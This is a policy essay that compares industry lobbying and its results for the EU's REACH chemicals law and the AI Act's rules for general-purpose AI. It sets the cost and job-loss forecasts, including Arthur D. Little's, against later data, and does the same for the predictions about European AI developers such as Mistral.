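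The same exercise for REACH uses four provisions. Registration of older substances above 10 tonnes scores 10 in both the draft of May 2003 and the final law. Between the draft and the final law, registration of low-volume substances falls from 10 to 4, registration of polymers falls from 10 to 0, and compulsory replacement of hazardous substances rises from 0 to 5. If industry wanted none of these provisions, it won 11 of 30 points (37 per cent) measured from the draft, but lost 19 points compared with the old law. That assumption fits the American chemical industry, which wanted voluntary measures, better than it fits Cefic.

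Even a comparison that starts from the May draft misses earlier concessions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry wins concessions in EU chemical regs* (2003) reported that fierce lobbying had already made that draft weaker than the 2001 White Paper. Friends of the Earth's *Profits before health*, which accused Cefic of undermining REACH, starts its comparison in 2001 and so finds a larger retreat from the original plans.

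### Seven arguments in both fights

A share doesn't show which argument persuaded anyone, so the table below combines the two methods. The case for influence is strong if companies asked for a specific change, the text then changed that way and nobody else had an obvious reason to want it. It is moderate if others also wanted the change, and weak if the main demand failed or the text matches the demand only in general terms.

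| Argument | What moved in REACH | What moved in the GPAI rules | Who else wanted the change | Case for influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses or risks, not the thing itself | Firms could get permits for many hazardous substances by controlling the risk; tonnage bands stayed | Duties on models stayed, but risk assessment shrank to the top tier | The Commission's enterprise department; France, Germany and Italy | Moderate for REACH, weak for GPAI |
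| Small firms will suffer | Less test data for low-volume substances | Exemption for open-source models; a high computing threshold | Two new member states; open-source groups | Moderate for both |
| Production or talent will leave | General cuts in October 2003 | No identifiable clause | Heads of government; a chemical workers' union | Moderate for REACH, weak for GPAI |
| The rules are unworkable | Polymers exempt; one registration per substance | Duty on "appropriate" interpretability deleted; a computing threshold in place of a test of capability | Britain and Hungary, on joint registration | Moderate for specific defects, weak otherwise |
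| Trade secrets will leak | Wider confidentiality; protection in joint registration | Exceptions to outside evaluation in the Code; the public data summary grew | Nobody obvious for REACH; the US government, on experts | Strong for REACH, moderate for the Code |
| Voluntary schemes suffice | Nothing; registration stayed compulsory | A voluntary Code, but as a way to meet binding duties | France, Germany and Italy | Failed for REACH, weak for GPAI |
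| The law is a trade barrier | Lighter rules on chemicals in finished goods; replacement rules passed anyway | Nothing; GPAI dates did not change | The US and other trading partners | Moderate for REACH, weak for GPAI |

The most common complaint, that the rules were unworkable, is also the hardest to assess because companies used the word in two ways. In May 2003 people in the industry described the new REACH draft as more "workable and manageable" than the White Paper, Oil & Gas Journal reported. At Cefic's annual meeting a few weeks later, its president, Eggert Voscherau, lifted the 1,200-page draft over his head and told delegates that 30,000 companies would have to read and implement it, according to Process Engineering's *Weighty matters* (2003). Process Engineering's *REACH proposals do not suit industry* (2003) reports that Cefic and its British counterpart welcomed the Commission's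 large cuts that autumn but still called the rules unworkable.

An objection that stays the same after every revision doesn't show legislators what to change. Complaints about specific defects had more effect. DigitalEurope's complaint that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" may have led negotiators to choose a computing threshold, but the largest developers still faced the stricter duties.

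**Small firms.** Legislators justified softening both laws as help for small firms, but both changes apply to companies of any size. A multinational that makes five tonnes of a substance supplies the same reduced data as a family business. Meta can use the open-source exemption for any open model below the systemic-risk threshold.

Large companies had an interest in this argument, but so did people with no product to sell. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) names President Macron, on behalf of Mistral, and LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, as advocates of lighter rules for open models. In the chemicals case, some governments and Commission officials backed the cut in low-volume testing. Companies probably helped in both fights, but they had many allies.

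**Companies leaving Europe.** In 2003 Blair, Chirac and Schröder repeated the chemical industry's warning in their own words, and Leblond reported that they feared "deindustrialization". Their support could have strengthened the enterprise department against the environment department, and so plausibly led to the October cuts. But the warning was too general to match to any clause, and the largest cuts were probably made before the leaders' letter.

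The threat to leave Europe was less convincing in 2023 than in the REACH fight, because Sam Altman withdrew his threat. France, Germany and Italy took up the related argument that Europe needed its own AI companies, but it did not stop the binding duties for general-purpose models or the second tier of stricter duties for models with systemic risk.

**Trade secrets.** The confidentiality rules in REACH are the strongest candidate in either law for a change won by industry lobbying. Only the chemical companies stood to gain from more secrecy. Environmental groups wanted more disclosure, and governments could have made the law cheaper without more secrecy. The text moved towards the companies' position in 2003 and again in 2005. However, nobody has published direct evidence linking their lobbying to these changes, such as an official's note or an amendment in a company's wording.

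AI developers had less success with the same argument. They got exceptions to outside evaluation in the Code, but the public summary of training data, which several of them opposed, ended up covering more than Parliament had asked for. Authors and publishers, another industry with money and lawyers, wanted that summary.

**Trade barriers.** American companies came late to the REACH debate. Fred McEldowney, a former chemicals lobbyist in the US, said in 2003 that people there thought the proposal had come "out of nowhere", according to The Irish Times' *Watering down of EU regulations on chemicals proves power of lobbyists*. The US government got much of what it requested in 2003, when European manufacturers wanted the same changes. In 2006, it didn't get its way on replacing hazardous substances, an issue that divided Europeans.

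American pressure on the GPAI rules had a similar result. The pressure may have contributed to the last cuts in the Code, which European companies also wanted, but the duties began to apply on their original dates.

**Arguments that failed.** Industry would have gained most from its arguments for voluntary schemes and for regulating only uses, but both failed on their main point. REACH still sorts substances by tonnage, and the AI Act still regulates models. Industry's losses on single provisions are easier to miss, because nobody campaigns against a concession that companies did not get. In October 2006 the European engineering, car and aerospace industries complained in a joint position, Orgalim's *Proposal for Registration, Evaluation and Authorisation of Chemicals (REACH) COM (2003) 644*, that a vote in Parliament's environment committee had upset the Council's "delicate balance" between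 safety and competitiveness. When the law passed two months later, it included replacement plans that the Council had not wanted.

### What studies of many laws find

Two cases cannot show whether business usually wins in Brussels. Two large studies have tried to answer that question, and their answers differ.

Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, examined 56 Commission proposals from 2000 to 2008 and the 2,696 companies and associations that commented on the early drafts. She used a program that places texts on a line according to how often they use particular words. She counted a group as successful if the Commission's proposal, or later the final law, was closer to its position than the early draft had been. In about 80 per cent of cases, the program's placements matched what groups said about their own allies and opponents.

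Klüver found that groups were more likely to succeed when their side as a whole supplied more information, but that the length of a group's own paper made no difference. When a side's share of all the words submitted rose from 25 to 50 per cent, its members' chance of success rose by about 13 percentage points while the Commission was drafting and by about 10 points in the later negotiations. Companies, trade associations and citizens' groups did about equally well. Word count is a crude measure of information, since a longer paper counts for more whether or not it contains more information.

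Dür and colleagues studied 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 by interviewing Commission officials. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed 1,043 lobbying groups, 651 of them from business, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores could range from −100 to +100, measured from what would have happened without a law.

| Average score | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.8 | +25.2 |
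| High conflict between groups | −8.7 | +28.1 |
| Low conflict between groups | +9.6 | +15.8 |
| Parliament has an equal say | −2.6 | +30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | +23.6 | +14.1 |

On a simpler count, 39 per cent of business groups gained and 44 per cent lost, while 65 per cent of citizen groups gained and 12 per cent lost. Business did worse than citizen groups even when companies agreed with each other. The officials who supplied the positions had worked on the proposals, so their view of the outcomes may have favoured the Commission's allies. The researchers checked 251 of the positions against the groups' own consultation papers and found close agreement, but they had no such check on where the officials placed the outcomes.

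The two studies probably disagree partly because they use different baselines. If a company gets the Commission to halve a new duty between the early draft and the final law, Klüver counts that as a success, while Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall count it as a loss. Klüver also grouped trade associations with other organisations that represent one section of society, which can include trade unions, so her comparison is not quite between business and everyone else. In their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen conclude that business is no more influential than other interests, which is more cautious than saying that it does worse.

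Neither study covers REACH or the AI Act. Klüver left REACH out because more than 6,000 groups had commented on it, and analysing them would have taken more work than all her other cases combined. By her measure, the chemical industry would probably count as successful, since both the October 2003 proposal and the final law were closer to its position than the May draft was. Measured against having no law, the industry lost, as Dür and his colleagues would predict for a law over which conflict was fierce and Parliament had an equal say.

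The GPAI rules also fit the no-law prediction, but not the theory behind it, because the Commission did not propose them. Officials asked about disputes over the 2021 proposal might not have mentioned GPAI models at all. Loehr's (2022) master's thesis on the AI Act's public consultation, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, found that the smaller coalition of civil society groups did better than expected. But the thesis predates ChatGPT and the negotiations over foundation models.

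In the 2015 study, business scored best where Parliament had only a limited role. That fits what happened after the AI Act passed, when developers got the measure on third-party datasets removed from the Code of Practice, on which Parliament had no vote. The largest cuts to REACH fit less well, because the Commission made them in 2003 after one of the noisiest consultations it had ever held. But it made them before the formal proposal, a stage the study does not cover.

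Results also vary between laws of the same kind. Rasmussen found that Parliament, which many regard as a friend of environmental groups, weakened the Commission's proposal on emissions from vans, while trade unions won a dispute over truck drivers' hours in which the employers were divided. Sarkar (2012), in *Preference Attainment in Making of Chemical Policies in Europe*, used the consultation replies to score the EU's 2008 law on chemical labels and found a balanced compromise between institutions, governments and interest groups. The labelling law covers many of the same companies as REACH, but it put an existing United Nations system into EU law, so there was less to dispute.

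## Whether the harms forecast for REACH happened

The chemical industry quantified its warning that production would leave Europe, so the warning can be compared with what happened. The best-known estimates came from Arthur D. Little (ADL), a consultancy that the Federation of German Industries (BDI) hired to estimate the law's effect on Germany. ADL revised its forecast as the Commission revised the text. Mercer, another consultancy, estimated the effect on France for the chemical industry association UIC.

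Most of these figures come from *Cry wolf* (2004), a report by ChemSec, a Swedish group that campaigns on hazardous chemicals. ADL's last forecast appears in *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals Policy* (2004), a study by Ostertag, Marscheider-Weidemann and colleagues for Germany's environment agency. The official forecast comes from the European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003). A team at Tufts University in the United States made another forecast for the Nordic governments, and its director, Ackerman, summarised the results two years later in *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs* (2006). The ranges for indirect costs come from *Europe's Global REACH*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank that opposed the law.

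| Forecast | Who paid | Text assessed | Predicted loss or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL, 2002 | BDI | White Paper of 2001 | Up to 2.35 million German jobs and 6.4% of GDP |
| ADL, 2003 | BDI | Draft of May 2003 | 1.735 million German jobs and 4.7% of GDP |
| ADL, 2004 | BDI | Proposal of October 2003 | 1 to 1.23 million German jobs and 2.7–3.3% of industry's gross output |
| Mercer, 2003 | UIC and the French government | White Paper of 2001 | Up to 670,000 French jobs and 3.2% of GDP a year |
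| Mercer, 2004 | UIC | Proposal of October 2003 | 360,000 French jobs and 1.6% of GDP |
| Commission, 2003 | Commission | Proposal of October 2003 | €2.3 billion in direct costs over 11 years; €2.8–5.2 billion for companies that use chemicals |
| Tufts, 2004 | Nordic Council of Ministers | Proposal of October 2003 | €3.5 billion in direct costs over 11 years, plus 1.5 to 2.3 times as much in indirect costs |

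ADL's first two job-loss forecasts for Germany are larger than the workforce of the whole European chemical industry, which Eurofound's *European chemicals industry* puts at around 1.45 million in 2004. Most of the predicted losses would therefore have had to be at companies that use chemicals, such as textile mills and carmakers.

In late summer 2004, ADL consultants gave Parliament's industry committee two more figures, losses of 2.9 per cent of GDP and 24.7 per cent of production. This time Parliament's own research directorate had commissioned the work. Agence Europe's *MEPs regret that according to study by Arthur D. Little, REACH legislation* (2004) applied both figures to European industry. Ralf Baron of ADL said the work was independent but rested partly on an extrapolation from the German study, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Euro Parliament unveils REACH study*.

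The 24.7 per cent can hardly refer to all of European industry. By the Commission's figures, the chemical industry without pharmaceuticals made up about 8 per cent of EU manufacturing and 1.3 per cent of GDP, which puts manufacturing as a whole at about 16 per cent of GDP. Losing a quarter of that would have reduced GDP by about 4 per cent, well over the 2.9 per cent forecast. The figure more probably describes the chemical industry, since the study's remit was limited to that industry (CORDIS's *REACH to stifle innovation, hears Parliament committee*). But even with pharmaceuticals included, the industry made up only 2.4 per cent of GDP in the 15 older member states, according to the Health and Environment Alliance's *REACH Economic facts and figures* (2006). Losing a quarter of it would account for only 0.6 per cent of GDP, so most of the forecast loss would have to come from elsewhere.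 European Sources Online reported that Renato Brunetta, an Italian member of the centre-right, told the consultants that their approach was "worthy of the 19th century".

### Why the forecasts differed

The forecasters largely agreed about direct costs, meaning what companies would spend on testing and registering substances. René van Sloten of Cefic said so at the time and added that the debate was about indirect effects on innovation, competitiveness and the companies that buy chemicals. Ackerman found that ADL's estimate of direct costs was only slightly higher than the others. But ADL's estimate of indirect costs was 650 times its estimate of direct costs, and the highest ratio he knew of in any government, academic or campaign study was about six to one.

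ADL obtained this ratio with a static model, in which companies could respond to higher costs only by cutting production. In practice, a company could also raise its prices, share test data with a competitor, or switch to a safer substance that is cheaper to register. Ackerman calculated that in ADL's model a 1 per cent rise in costs reduced production by an average of 9 per cent. ADL also spread the costs over seven years instead of eleven, which raised the annual cost by more than half.

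Ackerman's criticism of how ADL combined the burdens is weaker. ADL estimated the effect of each burden separately and multiplied the shares of output that remained, so cuts of 10 and 20 per cent left 72 per cent. Ackerman thought this exaggerated the total loss, but adding the cuts would have left only 70 per cent. The exaggeration came from the size of the individual cuts, which ADL had derived from interviews.

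In February 2003, economists and chemicals experts examined those interviews at a conference at Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. According to the conference report, *Methodological problems of assessing the economic impacts of EU chemicals policy*, ADL relied on one to three people for its data on each industry, and some of them answered for several industries. Most worked for companies or trade associations, and some misunderstood the plans. ADL asked them to rank how exposed their industry was, then used the rankings as if they measured how far output would fall. It then scaled up the results from a few supply chains to all manufacturing, and from there to the whole economy. The agency was on the side of the German government that wanted the law, but the participants also came from several independent economic institutes. They praised ADL's detailed account of the textile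 chain and said it had helped to improve the rules, but concluded that nobody could validate ADL's totals for jobs and output.

ADL also did not forecast what would happen without REACH. The conference participants expected companies to replace about a third of the substances then in use within ten years even without the law. ADL counted such changes as effects of REACH.

Direct costs also cannot explain the changes in ADL's forecasts. Between the White Paper and the May 2003 draft, the Commission's estimate of direct costs rose from €2.1 billion to €12.6 billion, while ADL's forecast of job losses fell by a quarter. When the Commission then cut its estimate by 82 per cent, ADL cut its forecast by 29 to 42 per cent. The White Paper left much undecided, so ADL may have assumed harsher rules in 2002 than the Commission did. Even so, ADL's results depended mainly on its assumptions about delays,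 trade secrets and uncertainty.

The official estimates had weaknesses too. The Commission modelled how chemical producers and their customers would respond to higher costs, and expected companies to withdraw only 1 to 2 per cent of substances. But it acknowledged there was no fully reliable way to calculate costs for companies that use chemicals. For an earlier version of the plans, it had put indirect costs at €14–26 billion up to 2020, according to *Der Streit der Gutachter* (2003), a German review of the competing studies. Logomasini (2010), in *REACH EU Chemical Policy*, objected that the later estimate covered only registration. It did leave out most of what the authorities might later do, such as banning a substance or refusing permission to use it. She also said it ignored the effects of withdrawals, but the model included them.

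The €2.3 billion also assumed that companies would share a lot of data and that regulators would soon accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some laboratory tests. Slower progress on the predictions would by itself add €0.9 billion. In autumn 2004, the Dutch government, which then chaired the Council, had the consultancy Ecofys compare 36 studies. Ecofys settled on €4 billion as the best estimate of direct costs, mainly because it was less optimistic about computer predictions, as the environmental news service edie reported. Ecofys thought existing estimates of indirect costs were probably too high because they relied on companies' predictions about themselves.

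### The study that industry paid for

In March 2004, the Commission, Cefic and the employers' confederation UNICE agreed on further research, this time using case studies. A group of industry associations, including Cefic and the European carmakers, paid KPMG to do it. Unions, consumer and environmental groups sat on the working group that followed the study, and experts hired by the Commission checked the results. The summary, KPMG's *REACH* (2005), covers car making, flexible packaging and basic materials such as steel and cement.

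KPMG started with finished products such as car paint and printing ink, identified the substances essential to their performance, and traced them up the supply chain to the companies that made them. It called a substance vulnerable if testing and registering it would cost more than the total profit, in today's money, that its maker expected from it. The maker would then have a financial reason to stop selling it.

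KPMG ran this calculation on 74 substances in the car and packaging chains and found ten that were vulnerable. Only two of the ten were essential to the products, and one of those belonged to a package of substances that was profitable as a whole. Companies also said they would normally register a substance even where the calculation was unfavourable, because changing a recipe would mean new approvals and might lose them the customer. ADL's model left out this adaptation. Commission sources told McLauchlin that the study did not support the fear of an unacceptable burden on industry.

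The results were worse for small firms. At one small supplier, KPMG tested more than half the product range and found that 17 per cent of the substances were vulnerable, nearly all of them sold in amounts below 100 tonnes a year. At another company, registration cost up to 20 per cent of a year's turnover. The table below uses the costs KPMG used to show why low volumes matter so much. Its last column divides the cost of registering alone by ten years of production.

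| Tonnes made a year | Cost of registering alone | Cost per firm if two register together | Cost per kilogram over ten years, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €14,602 | €16,984 | €0.29 |
| 10 | €162,723 | €91,045 | €1.63 |
| 100 | €282,097 | €154,465 | €0.28 |
| 1,000 | €323,163 | €185,498 | €0.03 |

A company that makes 10 tonnes of a chemical pays about 50 times as much per kilogram to register it as one that makes 1,000 tonnes. The smaller company can halve its bill by sharing the work with a competitor, if it can find one and is willing to reveal what it makes. Below 10 tonnes, sharing does not help, because the paperwork costs more than the tests.

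Environmental groups overstated what KPMG had found. Kettle reported that Tony Long of WWF said "industry cannot demonstrate that REACH is bad for business" and that the study did not even show a problem for small businesses, but KPMG had found one. WWF and the European Environmental Bureau had also declined to endorse the study's cost figures and method before the results came out. The study did not support the Commission's claim that REACH would encourage innovation either, since the companies did not expect to spend more on research (Times Higher Education, 2005).

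The study covered a small number of companies that had volunteered, most of them large, and KPMG did not try to forecast jobs or GDP, so its results cannot directly refute ADL's totals. But when researchers examined actual substances, they found that withdrawals of essential ones, which were expected to spread losses through the economy, were rare.

### What happened to jobs and output

Losses as large as ADL forecast would have been easy to see. In 2009, after the financial crisis, German GDP fell by more than 5 per cent, roughly what ADL had said REACH would cost. That recession came before the first registration deadline, at the end of 2010, and the economy had recovered by 2011. The number of people in work in Germany rose from about 40 million in 2007 to about 45 million in 2019, after the last deadline.

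Labour market reforms and strong exports were raising employment during the same years, and it might have grown even more without REACH. But a loss of 1 to 2 million jobs from companies closing production would have left long lists of closed plants and withdrawn products. The German economy's record is incompatible with anything like ADL's forecasts, unless some other force created an equal number of jobs.

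The industry can fairly reply that ADL's highest figures were for a version of the law that the EU never passed. The cuts of October 2003 meant that companies did not have to register between 40,000 and 240,000 polymers, by Ostertag and colleagues' count, or assess the safety of about 20,000 low-volume substances in detail. If the forecasts helped to bring about these cuts, they may have prevented some of the harm they described. Nobody can therefore properly test the 2002 and 2003 figures.

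The reply does not work for ADL's 2004 forecast. ADL assessed the October proposal, which was close to the final law on registration, and still predicted more than a million lost jobs. The changes legislators made afterwards, such as joint registration and lighter test data for low-volume substances, are too small to explain the gap between a million lost jobs and no detectable loss.

The chemical industry's production was worth €417 billion in 2004 in the 25 countries that then made up the EU. Its sales in 2018 were €565 billion, and in 2019 the EU still exported €45 billion more in chemicals than it imported. The increase from 2004 to 2018 is about 35 per cent, only a little more than inflation, and the two figures cover slightly different things. The industry therefore did not shrink as the forecast 24.7 per cent loss of production implies, but it hardly grew in real terms. Growth had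 already slowed before REACH, from 3.2 per cent a year in the late 1990s to 1.4 per cent after 2000, according to Eurofound. Employment had also been falling in most member states during the 1990s, as companies automated.

**Withdrawn substances.** The Commission forecast that companies would withdraw 1 to 2 per cent of substances because of REACH. It expected them to register 30,000 substances, but by the last deadline, in May 2018, they had registered about 21,500, a shortfall of 28 per cent. Withdrawals caused by REACH almost certainly account for much less than the whole shortfall, because the 30,000 was an estimate based on an old inventory, companies were replacing substances all the time, and some will have cut production to below one tonne to avoid registering. But the shortfall is large enough that withdrawals could have exceeded the forecast.

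**Small firms.** Totals for the whole industry can test forecasts of ruin, but they are little help in judging what happened to small companies. In autumn 2003, companies and authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia tested parts of the draft law in a simulation and agreed that many small firms could not meet even the existing legal requirements without outside help. Maja Zippel of the German flavouring company Frey and Lau said in 2004 that REACH would "break our necks" unless legislators changed it, edie reported.

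Several official studies followed, but none could measure the full effect of the last REACH deadline on the companies most at risk, because they covered only the period before it. That deadline applied to substances made in amounts of 1 to 100 tonnes, the range in which KPMG had found nearly all the vulnerable substances. *The Consequences of REACH for SMEs* (Pelkmans and Schrefler, 2013) relied on earlier literature and interviews with a sample of firms. A later monitoring study for the European Commission looked at innovation, competitiveness and small firms between 2010 and 2013. The *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* is dated 5 March 2018, twelve weeks before the deadline.

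The direct cost of registration is also too small to show up in national or industry totals. If companies had paid twice what the Commission forecast, the cost would have been about €420 million a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of European chemical sales. So although the figures on jobs and output rule out ADL's forecast, they are consistent with the Commission's estimate, Ecofys's higher one, or a cost somewhat above both.

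### Europe's shrinking share of the world market

The industry's best evidence of harm is the fall in its share of world chemical sales, from 33 per cent to 17 per cent in the two decades before 2020. The share has since fallen to around 13 per cent, partly because the United Kingdom left the EU. The argument is that total sales understate the damage because they leave out the plants that companies would have built in Europe under lighter rules but built elsewhere.

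Europe's share of the world market can fall without its sales falling. Its sales of €565 billion were 17 per cent of a world market of about €3,300 billion. To keep its earlier share of 33 per cent, Europe would have needed to sell nearly €1,100 billion, almost twice what it did. Most of the growth in demand was in Asia, above all in China, which now accounts for over 40 per cent of world sales. Chemicals are expensive to ship relative to their price, and manufacturers prefer nearby suppliers, so much of that growth would have gone to Asian plants whatever the rules in Europe. Europe's share also began to fall years before REACH applied.

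REACH could still have contributed. Foreign companies that sell chemicals in the EU must register them too, so European producers are at no disadvantage in their home market. But a shirt dyed in Asia can enter the EU even if nobody has registered the chemicals used to make it, as long as those chemicals are not in the finished cloth. The Commission recognised this gap in 2003, and also that European exporters could lose sales abroad to companies that paid nothing because they did not sell in the EU. It expected both effects to be small because the cost increases were small.

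ChemSec compared the estimated cost of the October proposal with the industry's other expenses, as a share of its turnover:

| Cost | Share of turnover |
|---|---|
| Energy, 1996–2000 | 2.6–3.4% |
| Environmental protection, 1996–2000 | 1.9–2.9% |
| REACH, as the Commission estimated it | 0.05% |

ChemSec campaigned for the law, and the comparison leaves out indirect costs. But even if the true cost was five times as high, at 0.25 per cent of turnover, a 10 per cent rise in energy prices would have cost the average company slightly more. In August 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, European gas prices were more than ten times their usual level a few years earlier. Plants that make products such as ammonia were hit by the higher price on both their fuel and their raw material, because they use gas for both.

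This helps to explain why the heaviest closures came so long after REACH. When BASF announced in February 2023 that it would close an ammonia plant and several other units at Ludwigshafen, its largest site, it blamed high energy costs especially, but also overregulation and slow permits. At the same time it was building a large new complex in southern China. Companies have reason to blame regulation in public, since governments can change it. Still, the regulatory burden BASF described came from many laws, of which REACH was only one. The European Commission's *Cumulative cost assessment for the EU Chemical Industry* likewise covered many laws. It added up the costs of EU rules on chemicals, energy, emissions and other subjects from 2004 to 2014, without counting their benefits. A company may be able to bear each law and still invest elsewhere because of the total. That argument is reasonable,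 but it differs from ADL's, which attributed the whole loss to REACH.

### How forecasts for other laws turned out

Cost forecasts for environmental laws are more often too high than too low. Ackerman cites a study by the economist Winston Harrington and colleagues that compared forecast and actual costs for 28 American rules. The forecasts were more than 25 per cent too high for 14 rules, more than 25 per cent too low for 3, and roughly right for 11. Another study found overestimates in 11 of 12 cases. Most of these forecasts came from regulators, and industry's own forecasts have tended to be even higher.

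ChemSec's examples include the Clean Air Act amendments that the US Congress passed in 1990. Industry studies had predicted annual costs of $51–91 billion, and the US environment agency later estimated them at $22 billion. In the 1980s, European carmakers said that catalytic converters would add £400–600 to the price of a car, but the part itself came to cost £30–50. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the overestimate, because it omits the other changes that carmakers had to make. In another example, ADL put the cost of cleaner petrol and diesel at €75–80 billion. It revised its figures after Sweden and Finland had introduced the fuels, and concluded that it had overestimated costs by up to 55 per cent.

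ChemSec chose its examples to support a campaign, so they cannot show how common such errors are. They do help to explain how they arise:

- Forecasters underestimate how quickly companies find cheaper ways to comply. In 1974, American regulators limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC plastic. Companies developed new methods, and the cost was about a quarter of what the regulators' consultants had predicted.
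- Companies protest when an official estimate is too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to complain when it is too high.
- Forecasters often assess a draft that is stricter than the final law.

Customers sometimes correct an industry's estimates. Carmakers at first supported the oil companies' forecasts on cleaner fuels, but began to question those forecasts because they needed the fuels for more efficient engines. Nothing comparable happened with REACH, where many companies that buy chemicals feared losing suppliers.

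The White House budget office has argued the opposite. In 2005, it reviewed 47 American rules and found that officials had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22, underestimated it for 14 and been about right for 11. Ackerman replied that a difference this large could easily arise by chance, with a probability of 19 per cent. He also showed that the whole difference came from 13 workplace safety rules, for which regulators had overestimated the benefits more than they had underestimated the costs. His reply is convincing on costs, although he had a stake in the argument, having directed the Nordic study of REACH.

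The pattern fits ADL's forecast well. It is a poorer guide to the official estimates of registration costs, because REACH differs from most of the laws in these studies. Car companies and chemical plants reduced the cost of cutting pollution by inventing better equipment. A company that registers a substance mostly pays for laboratory tests the law requires, and it can save money only by sharing data or persuading the authorities to accept other evidence. The Commission had already counted on both in its €2.3 billion estimate, so that figure could more easily be too low than too high.

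## Whether the harms forecast for the AI rules happened

ADL's forecasts for REACH included figures that could be checked against later statistics. Opponents of the AI Act mostly forecast events, such as companies leaving, and rarely gave a date. The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission, the European Council* of June 2023 said that Parliament's text "could lead to" innovative companies moving abroad and investors withdrawing capital from European foundation models. It also forecast a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States.

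Jean-Noël Barrot, who succeeded Cédric O as France's digital minister, said that Parliament's position risked preventing Europeans from building systems like ChatGPT, according to AI Business' *France*. O wrote that the text would in effect prohibit European language models. He also warned that bureaucracy from the Act could kill Mistral, according to Bathgate's *Why Mistral AI could be Europe’s answer to US dominance*. In late 2023, DigitalEurope asked legislators not to regulate young model developers "out of existence" or "force them to leave", according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*.

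| Prediction | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovative companies will move abroad | June 2023 letter, DigitalEurope | Mistral is still in Paris; a Canadian company is taking over Aleph Alpha |
| Investors will abandon European foundation models | June 2023 letter | Mistral has raised more money in each of five rounds |
| Europeans will be unable to build language models | O, Barrot | Mistral released a trillion-parameter model in October, but has few European rivals |
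| OpenAI will leave the EU if it cannot comply | Sam Altman, who withdrew the threat within days | OpenAI has signed the Code and opened several EU offices |
| Compliance will cost small firms too much | Think tanks, DigitalEurope | Most of the estimates concern high-risk duties that have not started |

Most of these forecasts, like ADL's first ones, were about drafts that legislators later softened. But companies were still warning of damage to European AI when they asked for a delay in 2025, a year after the final text became public.

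### Whether investors left

Mistral is the best test of the investment forecast because O and the French government wanted to protect it most. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, describes the company's latest funding round as the largest equity fundraising by any European technology company. Each of Mistral's main rounds happened to fall close to a step in the Act's timeline.

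| Round | Amount | Valuation | Stage of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | About €240 million | Parliament adopted Article 28b the same week |
| December 2023 | €385 million | About €2 billion | Parliament and Council had reached a deal days earlier |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | €5.8 billion | The EU signed the Act the same week |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | GPAI duties had applied for five weeks |
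| September 2026 | €3 billion | Over €21 billion | The Commission had been able to enforce them for five weeks |

Investors negotiate for weeks or months before a round becomes public, so the exact dates mean little. But everyone who invested in Mistral knew that binding rules were either likely or already law, and they valued the company more highly each time. The June 2023 letter had warned of investors withdrawing their capital. One of the three people who initiated it was Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose fund La Famiglia took part in Mistral's first round that month. La Famiglia then merged with the American investor General Catalyst, which led the €600 million round a year later.

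Other European developers have raised money. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, started in Freiburg in 2024 and was worth more than $3 billion by the end of 2025. Yann LeCun, another signatory of the letter, left Meta and based his new company, AMI Labs, in Paris. It raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

European start-ups of all kinds raised $24 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $14.4 billion a year earlier, according to Crunchbase figures cited by Pipeline Road (2026). French start-ups had raised more by September 2026 than in all of 2025.

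European companies have, however, raised much less than American ones. In January 2025, the latest funding rounds of OpenAI and xAI were about ten times the size of Mistral's, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026, Anthropic had raised around $100 billion that year (The French Tech Journal, 2026), nearly thirty times Mistral's record round. The gap has grown, but by less than these figures suggest, because the second compares a year's fundraising with a single round.

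According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, Europe (including the United Kingdom) received about 12 per cent of the world's private investment in AI in 2023 and about 13 per cent in 2024, the year the Act became law. The share has probably fallen since, because the largest American funding rounds have grown so quickly.

This evidence shows that investors did not abandon European foundation models, so the literal forecast was wrong, but it does not show whether they would have invested more without the Act. Some of the money also came from public sources. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, took part in Mistral's first round, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission set up with private investors, co-led the latest. Governments that invest for strategic reasons may accept rules that would deter a private fund.

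### Whether Europeans could still build models

On 29 October 2026, Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure. The release contradicts the forecast that the rules would prohibit European language models, at least for the law as it passed.

The model also tests the stricter tier. The number of computing operations in its training run (x) is not public, but it can be estimated from the number of chips (n), the useful operations each performs per second (r) and the length of the run in seconds (t):

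x = n × r × t

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for recent hardware, the training run would have passed the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 30 days. A model of this size therefore probably falls under the systemic-risk duties, which did not stop Mistral from building it.

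Large 4 is still well behind the leaders. Cornelißen reports that on the day of its release it scored 26 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best open Chinese models scored 32, and the top closed models, from Google and Anthropic, scored 59 and 58. Large 4 did better at programming. By Mistral's own figures, it matched the best open model on one test and was slightly ahead on two others. It looked likely to lose its lead on one of those two soon, because the Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish an open model by 4 November that scored 67 per cent on that test, against 41 for Large 4.

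The Act does not easily explain this gap, because Chinese developers also work under binding rules and their open models are ahead of Mistral's. Since August 2023, those rules have required security assessments for many public chatbots. Mistral's 3,800 chips are a more obvious handicap, since American companies train on far larger clusters.

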